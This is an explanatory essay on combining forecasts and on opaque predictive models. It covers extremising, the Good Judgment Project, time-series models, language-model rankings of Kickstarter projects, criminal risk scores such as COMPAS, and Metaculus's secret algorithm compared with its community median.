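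The guarantee requires, roughly, that each additional expert's information adds less than the last, which is not always true. If two experts each see one of two coin tosses and must forecast whether the tosses match, each will say 50%. Their combined information gives the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

The prior matters as much as the overlap. If the three forecasters had started at 90%, each would have found evidence against approval, and if that evidence were fully independent, the combined probability would be only 14%. Pushing their 70% average further from 50% would then move it in the wrong direction. Choosing the right adjustment therefore requires the forecasters' starting points, which they seldom state.

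Switching to a different kind of average does not remove the need for extremising. The simple average is known to be underconfident, and *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that the same is true of every combination that stays within the range of the individual forecasts. In the example, every forecast is 70%, so any such combination must also give 70%.

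### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known use of extremising was in a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams competed to forecast events such as wars, elections and oil prices. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explained why the project's averages were too cautious. One reason is that random error pulls a mean towards 50%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be too high by at most one point but too low by many. This affects the median much less. The other reason is that sensible forecasters keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. That caution may be right for each forecaster, but it is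 excessive for the group, which has more information than any one member, and it affects the median too.

To correct both, they averaged first and then transformed the average p:

t(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

This multiplies the log-odds of p by a. Baron and colleagues took 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year, divided the forecasters on each question into those who rated themselves more and less expert, and then looked for the best a. The fourth column below shows what a forecast of 70% becomes with each value.

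| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | 70% becomes | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 89% | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 82% | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 93% | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 88% | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Scores improved by 9% to 29%. The less expert groups needed more extremising, as the theory predicts for people who think they are missing more information.

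These gains are not out-of-sample, because Baron and colleagues fitted the parameter a to the same questions. A single parameter is unlikely to overfit 80 questions badly, and the best values barely moved when they left out one question at a time. More seriously, they had dropped a question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremising worsens the score on such questions. If the average forecast is 70% and the event does not happen, the Brier penalty is 0.49. Extremising the forecast to 81% raises the penalty to 0.66, and extremising it to 93% raises it to 0.86. Moving from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, and moving to 93% only if they happen more than about 81% of the time.

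Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, worked with log-odds from the start. Their formula, which also has a single parameter, beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Baron and colleagues found that using log-odds seemed to work slightly better on their data than transforming the average probability.

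When a question has more than two possible answers, averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Multiplying the averaged log-odds by √3 lowers each outcome to 22% and the total to 66%. An aggregator can rescale the results to add up to 100%, but users need to know about this adjustment too.

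All of these formulas are public and simple enough to calculate by hand. The vendor in the drug example turned a median of 60% into 72%, which is what Baron and colleagues' formula gives with a = 2.34, their value for the less expert group's median. The vendor's secret algorithm might be nothing more than this formula. Extremising is therefore good evidence that a plain average can be improved, but it gives little reason to pay for a method that nobody can see.

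### How much came from the algorithm?

The Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to figures quoted in an AI Impacts blog post. These margins were much larger than the gains from extremising. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the best algorithms were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts, better than the simple average of a control group. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which the blog post accompanies, the official forecasts gave more weight to people who did better on various measures, and the amount of extremising depended on how diverse and sophisticated the forecasters were.

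The two sides of that comparison differ in their forecasters as well as their formulas. The control average came from ordinary forecasters. The project had trained many of its volunteers, put some in teams and selected the best as superforecasters, and *Forecasting Tournaments* credits all of this alongside the algorithms. By the blog post's rough breakdown, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these figures compound, the superforecaster teams' error was 39% to 50% below the crowd's. Much of the 60% could then have come from better forecasters working in better conditions.

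The evidence that track records can identify skilled forecasters is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) identified the top 2% of forecasters in each of the first three seasons, then compared crowds in the fourth. The elite crowd was more accurate than an ordinary crowd three times its size, both when its members stated probabilities and when they traded in a market. Choosing the people mattered far more than choosing between those two systems. Because the elite were selected on their results in earlier seasons, luck on the test questions cannot explain the result.

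Atanasov and colleagues also report that weighting forecasters by past accuracy consistently beats treating them equally. Much of the economic evidence favors equal weights, but the project had thousands of people answering hundreds of questions over several years. Few buyers have records long enough for the gain from weighting to exceed the error introduced by estimating the weights. Those who do could also drop the weaker forecasters and take a plain average of the rest.

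### Learning from thousands of series

A model can also get more data by learning from many series at once. A single product's sales history may contain only a few dozen observations, too few to fit a complicated model. A "global" model estimates one set of parameters from thousands of products, so the random errors in any one series matter less.

Complex models did well in later rounds of the forecasting competitions that had once favoured simple methods. The winning method in the fourth competition, M4, held in 2018, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, which forecast the part of each series that smoothing could not capture. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, add that combinations of standard statistical models performed similarly. In the fifth competition, M5, which covered sales of Walmart products, many high-ranking methods combined several models.

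Montero-Manso and Scharth cite evidence that on many datasets neural networks fit past data worse than classical models but forecast better. The networks' advantage therefore does not seem to come mainly from finding intricate patterns. Learning from many series probably makes them less prone to overfit any one series, even though they are more complex.

Newer "foundation models" extend the idea to large collections of unrelated series. Chronos and TimesFM, both from 2024, can forecast a series outside their training data without refitting, and Chronos-2 followed in 2025. It is not settled whether they outperform simple models when the data are well prepared. Montero-Manso and Scharth cite a 2025 study in which ARIMA, after careful data cleaning, matched or beat foundation models on the Monash archive, a standard collection of test series.

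Their own system, released in June 2026, learns entirely from simulated data. To teach it to combine forecasts, they fed the same random shocks to an exponential smoothing model and an ARIMA model, then mixed the two resulting series in random proportions. They trained a neural network on many such mixtures, and it learned to forecast a mixture directly, without first fitting the two models and estimating their weights. On several datasets of real series, it beat the best published results in the Monash comparison.

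Montero-Manso and Scharth then compared the learned combination with an equal-weight average of two other networks, one trained only on smoothing models and the other only on ARIMA models. The learned combination had the lower error on 59% of the yearly tourism series and 55% of the quarterly series from the first M competition, but on just over 50% of the M4 series and only 48% of the yearly series from the first M competition. These percentages don't measure the size of the gains, which Montero-Manso and Scharth describe as modest. The equal-weight average also combined two neural networks, so the result supports simplicity only in the final step. A buyer could reasonably use complicated models and then average their forecasts.

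Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, propose a method that gives less weight to forecasts far from the current consensus and pulls the weights towards values based on each forecaster's past accuracy. It outperformed leading benchmarks on the M5 data and on the US survey of economists, where Elliott and Liao had found that estimated optimal weights beat the average only about half the time. It did consistently well when the past record and the current forecasts had similar influence. The method is complicated, but Su and colleagues published it, so a user with the same forecasts can repeat the calculation.

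A large model's good overall record can hide systematic errors on particular kinds of series. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a network the usual way, by minimising average error across simulated series, and checked a limit that 95% of outcomes should fall below. The limit was right on average but systematically wrong for series that depended on their own past in certain ways. A retailer could therefore see excellent results over ten thousand products while one type of product always got misleading forecasts. A different training objective nearly removed the problem, with negligible loss of accuracy.

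### When the best model beats the average

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether averaging helps when some forecasters are much better than others. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. About twenty language models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, to rank them by how much each would raise. The ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best of three investors and 0.19 for a crowd of 346 managers. All the models are now at least a generation old, and there is a separate literature on AI systems that forecast events.

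Combining rankings rarely helped. An ensemble of the three best models scored about 0.69, and adding weaker models lowered the score further. Combining Gemini's rankings with the best investor's lowered its score to 0.67. Gemini with GPT-5 Mini was the only pair that beat Gemini alone, scoring 0.77, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A weak member harms an average when it adds errors of its own without much new information. Suppose two forecasters' standardised scores have correlations R₁ and R₂ with the outcome and r with each other. The average of the two then has a correlation with the outcome of

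R = (R₁ + R₂) / √[2(1 + r)]

If the better forecaster has a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, the weaker one improves the average only by exceeding these values:

| Correlation between the two forecasters | Weaker forecaster must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 |

Csaszar and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models. At 0.58, the formula gives a combined score of 0.67 for Gemini and the best investor, which matches the actual result. At 0.2, the same investor would have raised the score to 0.77. A mediocre forecaster can therefore be worth including if her errors are different enough, while a near-copy of the best forecaster must be almost as good to be worth including. But the formula is only approximate for rankings. The three-model ensemble scored below each of its members, which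 is impossible under the equivalent formula for three.

This is a counterexample to averaging everything available, but it's weaker evidence for relying on one model. Csaszar and colleagues identified Gemini as the best after they knew the outcomes, while averaging doesn't require choosing a model. With 30 projects, they couldn't distinguish Gemini from the other leading models. In a second test with 26 projects, the models' ranking correlated at 0.54 with their ranking in the first, and the leaders stayed among the strongest. A buyer could have used the first test to discard the weak models, but not to pick the best one with confidence.

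Which forecaster did better also depended on what the researchers measured. The five projects that the crowd of managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. The crowd was therefore more useful for choosing investments, although the investor ranked the full set of projects more accurately. A model's record is a useful guide only after the buyer has decided which errors matter.

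### Commercial secrecy and gaming

Baron, Satopää, Su and their colleagues published their methods, so the case for complexity does not by itself justify secrecy. The main commercial argument for secrecy is that good forecasting is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. According to Atanasov and colleagues, finding elite forecasters means following thousands of people across hundreds of questions over several years. If a firm published these forecasters' names and weights, competitors could hire them without paying for the search. If firms expected this, fewer would do the search. The argument is much weaker when the secret is a one-line formula from a journal.

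Another reason is that people can game a method they understand. Su and colleagues cite a finding that aggregates improve when they give more weight to forecasters who often update their predictions. If a platform announced such a rule, a volunteer who wanted more influence could make trivial updates every day, and frequent updating would no longer be a sign of care. Someone with a stake in the outcome could do the same to move a published probability. Secrecy makes this harder, although it also prevents outsiders from noticing that a rule is easy to exploit.

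Neither argument justifies withholding a model's record, though both can justify withholding its method. A list of dated forecasts and outcomes shows how accurate a model was without revealing its forecasters or their weights. Competitors would find it hard to work out the weights from the combined forecasts alone, and a volunteer would not learn how to gain influence. A vendor that sells its current forecasts can deposit them with a third party and publish them once the outcomes are known. Csaszar and colleagues did much the same when they placed their models' predictions in a public archive before the fundraising ended. They could score proprietary models from several companies without seeing inside any of them.

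A forecasting business can keep its methods private and still compete on accuracy, and some firms already advertise their results. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *How accurate are the Superforecasters?* that the superforecasters beat the competing research teams in the IARPA tournament by 35% to 72%. The individual forecasts would be more useful to buyers than the winning margin, though, because buyers could then choose their own measure of accuracy and check the result against a plain median.

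Clients may have good reasons to keep the forecasting questions they commission confidential, since a question about a possible merger can reveal that one is under discussion. An outside auditor could score the forecasts and publish only the totals. The vendor would also have to disclose when it changed its algorithm, because buyers might otherwise trust a new model based on the old one's accuracy.

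## The case for refusing opaque models in decisions about people

A buyer can see from a model's published record how often it is right, but that record is much less useful to a prisoner whose parole depends on one score. Even if the model is right about 70% of prisoners, he needs to know whether it is right about him, and he can't tell from its overall accuracy that a clerk typed the wrong number of arrests into his file.

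Rudin therefore wants models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable in themselves, which means designers should restrict them to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points system. She rejects the common compromise of keeping an opaque model and adding a second one to explain it.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. Rudin argues that if it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the original the other 10% of the time.

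Two models can also make the same predictions from different factors. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record alone, and both are correlated with race in the local data. A second model, built to explain the first, might include race and reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that black defendants score high. A black defendant would then hear that he scored high because of his race, although the first model never used it. An explanation could also leave out a factor that the original model does use.

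An analyst can test a model's accuracy without any explanation of it, so Rudin goes too far when she concludes that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the model. Explanations can also help developers find faults. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some images, which identified the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's health. She accepts that an explanation model would have been enough to reveal this. Her argument is stronger for the person the decision affects, who needs the real reasons for it.

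Some defenders of opaque models would offer people a counterfactual explanation, a small change to their data that would have reversed the decision. A lender might tell an applicant that he would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Anyone who can run the model can check this. But such an explanation doesn't help a decision-maker weigh facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers the seriousness of the charge may give that seriousness too little weight.

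### Why a simple model is probably available

Rudin thinks interpretable models are seldom less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age, debts or previous convictions, and her case would be much weaker if they usually were. She argues that when many different models fit such data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Many models can fit equally well, partly because quite different weights can rank people in nearly the same order, as with the two correlated predictors earlier. Chance also plays a part, since whether someone reoffends depends partly on events after release that no file contains. This limits the accuracy of every model, and quite different models can come close to that limit. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them uses only three variables and whole-number points.

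This argument is about likelihood, since a large set of good models could still contain no simple one. Rudin supports it mainly with her own experience. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results brought larger gains because it exposed faults in the data that the team could then correct. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she allows that one may exist. Her evidence is weaker for images, where neural networks have brought large gains and interpretability is harder to define.

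A simple model may also be hard to find. Rudin's group looks for the one that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it improves accuracy on the training data by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules would take far too long, so their program, CORELS, uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS found the best list in under a minute. The list has three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

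### Data errors and Glenn Rodríguez

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, which staff fill in from records and an interview. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁷ = 0.75

The 1% is an assumption, and the calculation covers the whole questionnaire. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs. But some of those inputs combine several items, and *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) puts the number of items behind the score for violent reoffending at up to 26.

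| Items entered | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 137 (whole questionnaire) | 75% |
| 26 (violent reoffending score) | 23% |
| 3 (age, sex, previous offences) | 3% |

Many errors will make no difference to the result. With a secret formula, though, the person affected can't tell which ones do.

Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who went to prison as a teenager for his part in a fatal armed robbery. Twenty-six years later, after a decade without a disciplinary infraction, he applied for parole in New York. In July 2016 the board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Rodríguez managed to find out that a staff member had answered "yes" to question 19, on whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues".

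Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong but not how much it affected his score, so he compared forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score had fallen from 8 to 1 on the ten-point scale when staff reassessed him and changed only that answer. Rodríguez complained, and the official responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change. But nobody issued a new score, and he went back before the board in January 2017 with the old one. He eventually won parole and left prison that May.

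Secrecy explains only part of this. With a public formula, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score in minutes, without relying on other prisoners to show him their forms. But the prison also failed to correct a mistake that its own official had acknowledged, which could have happened with even the simplest score. And Question 19 asks for an evaluator's opinion, which would be no more reliable if the weights were published.

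### Reconstructing the formula

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violent recidivism score as a weighted sum but doesn't reveal the weights. Being older now, or at first arrest, lowers the score. Higher scores on three subscales raise it. These cover violence, work and education, and noncompliance, such as failure to follow court orders. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tested this description on the Broward County data in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*.

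Rudin and colleagues plotted score against age for people whose current arrest was their first and who had no known points on any subscale. Only age should affect these people's scores, so the plot should have been a straight line, but it was a curve. An extra year lowered the raw score by 0.205 at age 20 but by only 0.026 at age 50, about an eighth as much. The curve is based on 92 people, and the researchers had to assume that these people also had no points on the items missing from the data.

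Northpointe's representatives replied that the equation in the guide was "clearly informal" and that explaining how the model transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they were right about age. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a clearer link between the score and criminal record began to appear, which weakens their original finding that the link was slight. If the formula had been public, nobody would have had to guess how it used age or criminal record.

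The secrecy may have hurt the company too. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores than white ones, even after allowing for age and criminal record. ProPublica's statistical model put people into three broad age bands, which Rudin and colleagues think was too crude. They found at most a weak link between race and the scores after allowing for age more carefully, but only the company can say for certain who is right.

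Other scores looked too low. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. A typing error or some feature of the formula could explain the score, but Rudin and colleagues could not tell which.

### Vendors and the cost of mistakes

A company that sells risk scores gets paid even when a score is wrong, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of the mistake. Rudin compares such companies to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. She adds that a vendor has little reason to look for a simpler model, since nobody would pay a licence fee for three rules that a judge could memorise.

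Wexler reports that New York City's medical examiner fought for years to keep defendants from seeing the code of its DNA analysis program. When a federal judge ordered its release to one defendant, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

Some vendors disclose a good deal about their software, although their competitors say that disclosure would ruin them. The developer of STRmix, another DNA program, lets defence experts examine its code under a court order that restricts what they may do with it. The developer says STRmix has 54% of the American market, and told Wexler that the business depends more on training and support than on the code. According to Rudin and colleagues, even Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent by 2020. In a law article, Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal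 cases at all.

Rudin also suggests a milder rule than her proposed ban. Anyone introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This would put the burden of proof on the seller, as Green and Armstrong want, and let the public see how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the score's method was secret and he could not test its accuracy.

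In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence without dissent. The court reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue that the resulting scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

The justices did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from making it the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision. They also required every report that contains a score to carry warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret and that the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

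The court's handling of gender shows the weakness of this solution. The state maintained that COMPAS only compares each person with others of the same sex, while Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk. The justices never established which was true, yet they held that using gender made the score more accurate. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The court was partly responsible for that lack of understanding, because it had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the system.

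Northpointe has since said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues point out that the agency is not the person being scored. A judge who is warned that the weights are secret also still doesn't know how far to discount the result.

### Objections

A public formula does not control how people use the score. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to Rudin and colleagues, argues that estimated risk is only one part of a decision and that no equation governs the rest. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that New York's parole board had turned down some people despite low COMPAS scores. In 90% of the sampled interviews, the board gave the original crime as at least part of its reason.

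The way a score is used can cause great harm, as it has in Louisiana. The state's corrections department and university researchers built a score called TIGER to decide which prisoners needed counselling or training. A 2024 law then barred anyone with a moderate or high score from having a parole hearing. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the state had cancelled the hearing of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 with a clean disciplinary record, because his score was moderate. Most of the score's inputs are facts about the past that prisoners cannot change. Alexander said he had no idea how the score worked, but knowing the exact formula would not have saved his hearing.

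Simple scores contain errors too. In California, someone using a very simple scoring system entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant had. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. Fewer inputs mean fewer chances of a mistake, but each input then has more influence on the result. A defence lawyer or prosecutor can check a simple public score by recalculating it before the hearing, but this advantage is lost if neither does.

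The most serious objection is that refusing a more accurate model can harm people. Suppose 1,000 prisoners would not reoffend if released. An opaque model wrongly rates 250 of them as high risk. The best transparent model catches the same number of actual reoffenders but wrongly rates 280 as high risk. Insisting on transparency would then keep 30 more people in prison who would not have reoffended. Rudin's proposed ban avoids this harm because it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. It leaves open how much accuracy, if any, is worth giving up for a score that people can contest.

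Rudin and colleagues do not want to abolish risk scores. They argue that judges who decide without data are also black boxes, and are more biased and less consistent than a statistical model that the public can inspect and correct.

### The law

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. That left the Wisconsin ruling in place without settling the question for other states. Credit applicants have somewhat more protection, since federal law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

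Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision, and so falls under Article 22, if the lender draws strongly on it.

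The Court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The Court held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company might meet this requirement by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, but handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

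Rudin had complained that the GDPR did not clearly require explanations to be accurate. The words "actually applied" partly address that complaint, but the ruling accepts counterfactual explanations, which she considers inadequate, and companies may still use opaque models. Police and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive, so neither ruling applies directly to parole scores.

The EU AI Act lists credit scoring and some police assessments of reoffending risk as high-risk uses. Developers of such systems must document them, make their output interpretable enough for users to apply properly, and allow for human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them, but it doesn't require a model that anyone can follow from start to finish. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital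 Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring.

### Where the three views part

People who favour the simple average, people who trust a good record and people who would refuse opaque models disagree on four points:

1. whether complexity improves accuracy out of sample;
2. whether there are enough outcomes to learn from;
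3. whether the people affected can find and contest errors;
4. whether outsiders can check the model.

Defenders of simple averages doubt that complexity helps much, largely because records are usually short. Rudin shares the doubt even for courts and lenders, which have thousands of past cases, because she expects a simple model to do as well on them as a complex one. Those who trust a track record think outsiders can judge a model from its dated forecasts alone. Rudin gives most weight to whether people can contest errors, which matters far more for a parole score than for an inflation forecast. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, rely on a secret model to forecast inflation and refuse to let one influence a prison sentence.

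## Metaculus's proprietary algorithm against its community median

Many people would accept a secret model for forecasting public events if it were accurate enough. Metaculus ran such a model alongside a published formula for more than seven years. Both used the same forecasters and questions, so outsiders could compare their accuracy without seeing how the secret model worked.

### Two ways to combine the same forecasts

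When Metaculus published *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* in 2016, its aggregate was still a plain median of all the predictions on a question. Few users had a better Brier score than this median. Metaculus had also tried other methods on its first 48 resolved questions, a small sample for choosing between them. Their scores were between 0.12 and 0.18, and Metaculus concluded that with a better method, almost nobody would beat the crowd.

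The Metaculus Prediction followed in June 2017. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site, explained the rationale that August in Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017). He thought that with enough people, questions and data, a platform could correct its probabilities using past accuracy and identify the really good predictors. The algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with better records and extremised the result, but its details were proprietary.

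The Community Prediction's method is public and much simpler, which makes it a transparent model, though not a simple average. Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. It then takes the weighted median, the point with half the weight on either side. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 5% of the weight, the newest 12 have about half, and the oldest have almost none.

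### The 24% claim

*A framework of prediction technologies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the algorithm's advantage over the median at 24% on yes-or-no questions and 9% on numerical ones from 2015 to 2021. A commenter checked the scores on Metaculus and could not find any breakdown that came near 24%. The post's author replied that the figure came from "postdictions".

A postdiction is the algorithm's forecast for an old question, calculated with data from all the other questions, including those that resolved later. Suppose a user joined in 2016 and had become one of the site's best forecasters by 2020. A postdiction for a 2016 question would weight her forecast heavily, although nobody knew in 2016 that she deserved it. The calculation excludes the question's own outcome, so postdictions may fairly indicate how the algorithm would perform once it had a long history of data. But they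 are not an out-of-sample test, because no user could have had these forecasts at the time.

The postdictions had an average log score of 0.519 on 885 yes-or-no questions, and the median had 0.419. A log score is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and on Metaculus higher was better. The 24% is the gap between the two scores divided by the median's score. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so these positive scores must include an added constant, and the percentage depends on its size. If the constant were larger by 1, the same gap would be a 7% lead.

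The gap of 0.1 means that the probability of the actual outcome was typically 7% to 11% higher in the postdictions than in the median, depending on the base of the logarithm. For the forecasts that the algorithm made in real time, the gap at resolution was 0.011, or about 1% more probability. The median's score was almost the same in both comparisons, so hindsight accounted for about nine-tenths of the claimed advantage.

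The commenter also compared the real-time Brier scores:

| When forecasts are scored | Median, all questions | Algorithm, all questions | Median, from July 2018 | Algorithm, from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the question resolves | 0.121 | 0.116 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| When forecasting closes | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| Averaged over the question's life | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.156 |

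The algorithm led over the whole period, but on questions from July 2018 onward, the median led at all three scoring times. The algorithm's overall lead must have come from earlier questions. Metaculus probably knew many of those outcomes while it was building and adjusting the algorithm, which is a reason to give the later questions more weight. The commenter chose July 2018 as the starting month, though, and a different choice might have changed the result.

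On numerical questions, the algorithm continued to outscore the median. From July 2018, its log score at resolution was 2.35, compared with 2.28 for the median, and it led by 3% to 5% at the three scoring times. These percentages have the same flaw as the 24%. The gap at resolution means the algorithm typically gave the true value 5% to 7% more probability.

Metaculus's published scores for both aggregates were thus enough for an outsider to correct an exaggerated claim about a secret model.

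### Period, question type and scoring time

For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for the algorithm and 0.108 for the median. A later tally of all questions, with each score averaged over the time the question was open, gives 0.122 for the algorithm and 0.127 for the median.

A difference of 0.001 is too small to distinguish from luck. If the two forecasts typically differ by five percentage points, the difference between their squared errors on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.033, so the average difference over 900 questions has a standard error of about 0.001. A lead of 0.005 over that many questions is harder to attribute to luck but still modest. It is about the amount a forecaster adds to her expected Brier score by missing the true probability by seven percentage points on every question.

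Changes in the crowd may explain why the algorithm gained and then lost its lead over the median. Metaculus users seem to have been underconfident as a group before about 2020 and less so afterwards. Extremising makes the combined forecast less accurate once forecasters have corrected their underconfidence themselves. The dates don't match perfectly, since the median was already ahead on questions from July 2018. Metaculus staff similarly explained the algorithm's poor log score on numerical questions about AI by saying that the crowd was overconfident and extremising made this worse.

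The algorithm probably did better again after 2021. If the median had kept the lead it held from July 2018, the algorithm's overall lead would have shrunk towards zero as newer questions accumulated, but it was still 0.005 in the later tally. The scores aren't enough to tell whether Metaculus had improved the algorithm or the newer questions happened to suit it.

Scores depend far more on when forecasts are scored than on which aggregate is used. For questions resolved by March 2023, the Community Prediction scored 0.092 at resolution but 0.126 over the questions' lives. Forecasts are better near the end because forecasters know more by then. Comparing one method's score at resolution with the other's score over time could therefore create a gap several times as large as any real difference between the two methods.

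### Picking the best forecasters

A Metaculus employee tested whether the site could forecast better by using only its best forecasters. The test covered 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee ranked users by the reputation they had before the question opened, then combined the forecasts of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 using the Community Prediction's formula.

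None of these groups clearly beat the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. The best five did worse than all the other users combined, and groups of 20 or more beat the other users only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing the users with the worst reputations made the crowd's score slightly worse. The algorithm beat all of these alternatives in most comparisons, though its advantage over the median may have been smaller on questions with many forecasters.

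Crowd size explains part of this. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.3, averaging five forecasters reduces the error variance to 44% of one forecaster's, and averaging 200 reduces it to 30%. To match the crowd of 200, each of the five would need an error variance about 31% below the typical user's, while each member of a group of 30 would need one only about 6% below. The algorithm avoided this trade-off by giving good forecasters more weight without discarding everyone else.

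The test's validity depended on the reputation score, which measured how many points a user had earned relative to others. Early forecasts usually earned more points than late ones, so an accurate user who tended to forecast late could have a poor reputation. New users started slightly below zero, so removing the "worst" forecasters may mostly have removed newcomers. Small groups also had a disadvantage on long-running questions because their forecasts could become outdated, while a large crowd kept producing new ones.

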